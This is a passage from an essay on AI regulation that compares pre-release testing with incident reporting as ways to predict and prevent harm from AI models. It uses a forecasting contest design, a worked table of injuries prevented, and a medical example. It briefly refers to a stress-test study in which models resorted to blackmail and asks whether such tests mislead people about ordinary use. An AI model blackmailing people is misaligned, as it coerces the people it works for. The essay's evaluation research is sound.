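The case for fearing untested models would be stronger if the test team clearly beat the control team and the no-change forecast, for several developers' models, and did especially well on the harms that changed most. It would be stronger still if the team with both kinds of evidence did no better than the test team. Test results would then contain information that outsiders couldn't get in any other way, and users of untested models would lack it.

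If the report team won instead, particularly in the round before release, regulators would have good reason to spend more on investigating incidents and less on benchmarks. If it won only in the second round, the result would mean only that a few weeks of use reveal more than months of testing. That would be an argument for releasing models to small groups first.

Testing Sacks's complaint about the blackmail study would require a separate comparison. The organisers could show stress tests to a random half of the test team and withhold them from the other half. If the forecasters who saw the stress tests expected far more misbehaviour than the auditors found, and the others' forecasts were closer, that would show that stress tests mislead people about ordinary use, even people whose job is to read them carefully. If the stress tests improved the forecasts, the complaint would be much weaker.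 Neither result would show how newspaper readers react to stress tests.

### Predicting harm and preventing it

The practice that predicts harm better may prevent less of it. Suppose a group of faults would cause 1,000 injuries if left unrepaired, spread evenly among the faults. Testing finds half of the faults before release. Incident reports reveal 90% of them, but only after 60% of the injuries have happened. Developers repair 80% of the faults they learn about.

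| | Faults found | Injuries still avoidable when found | Faults repaired once found | Injuries prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Testing alone** | 50% | 100% | 80% | 400 |
| **Reports alone** | 90% | 40% | 80% | 288 |

Reports give a much fuller picture of what is wrong, but testing prevents more injuries because it comes first. If the reports came in after only 10% of the injuries, they would prevent 648, more than testing does. What developers do with the information matters as much as when they get it. If they repaired only half of the faults that tests found, because a test result is easier to dismiss than a customer's injury, testing would prevent 250 injuries, fewer than reporting.

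Accurate predictions can even do harm. In an invented but medically realistic example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer. It builds a model that correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the treatment would have helped these patients. They die sooner without it, and the model's predictions look at least as accurate as before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that hospitals should judge such models by their effect on treatment decisions and on patients.

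A forecasting contest therefore can't show which practice regulators should require. To find out, researchers would have to assign practices to companies at random and compare the harm that followed. They might recruit several hundred companies that build products on other developers' models, pay for outside testing at a third of them, set up a well-run incident reporting system at another third, and leave the rest as they are for a year. Auditors would then sample real use at every company, and all the companies would have to act on any serious danger discovered. There are too few frontier developers for such a trial, so its results would apply most directly to products built on their models.
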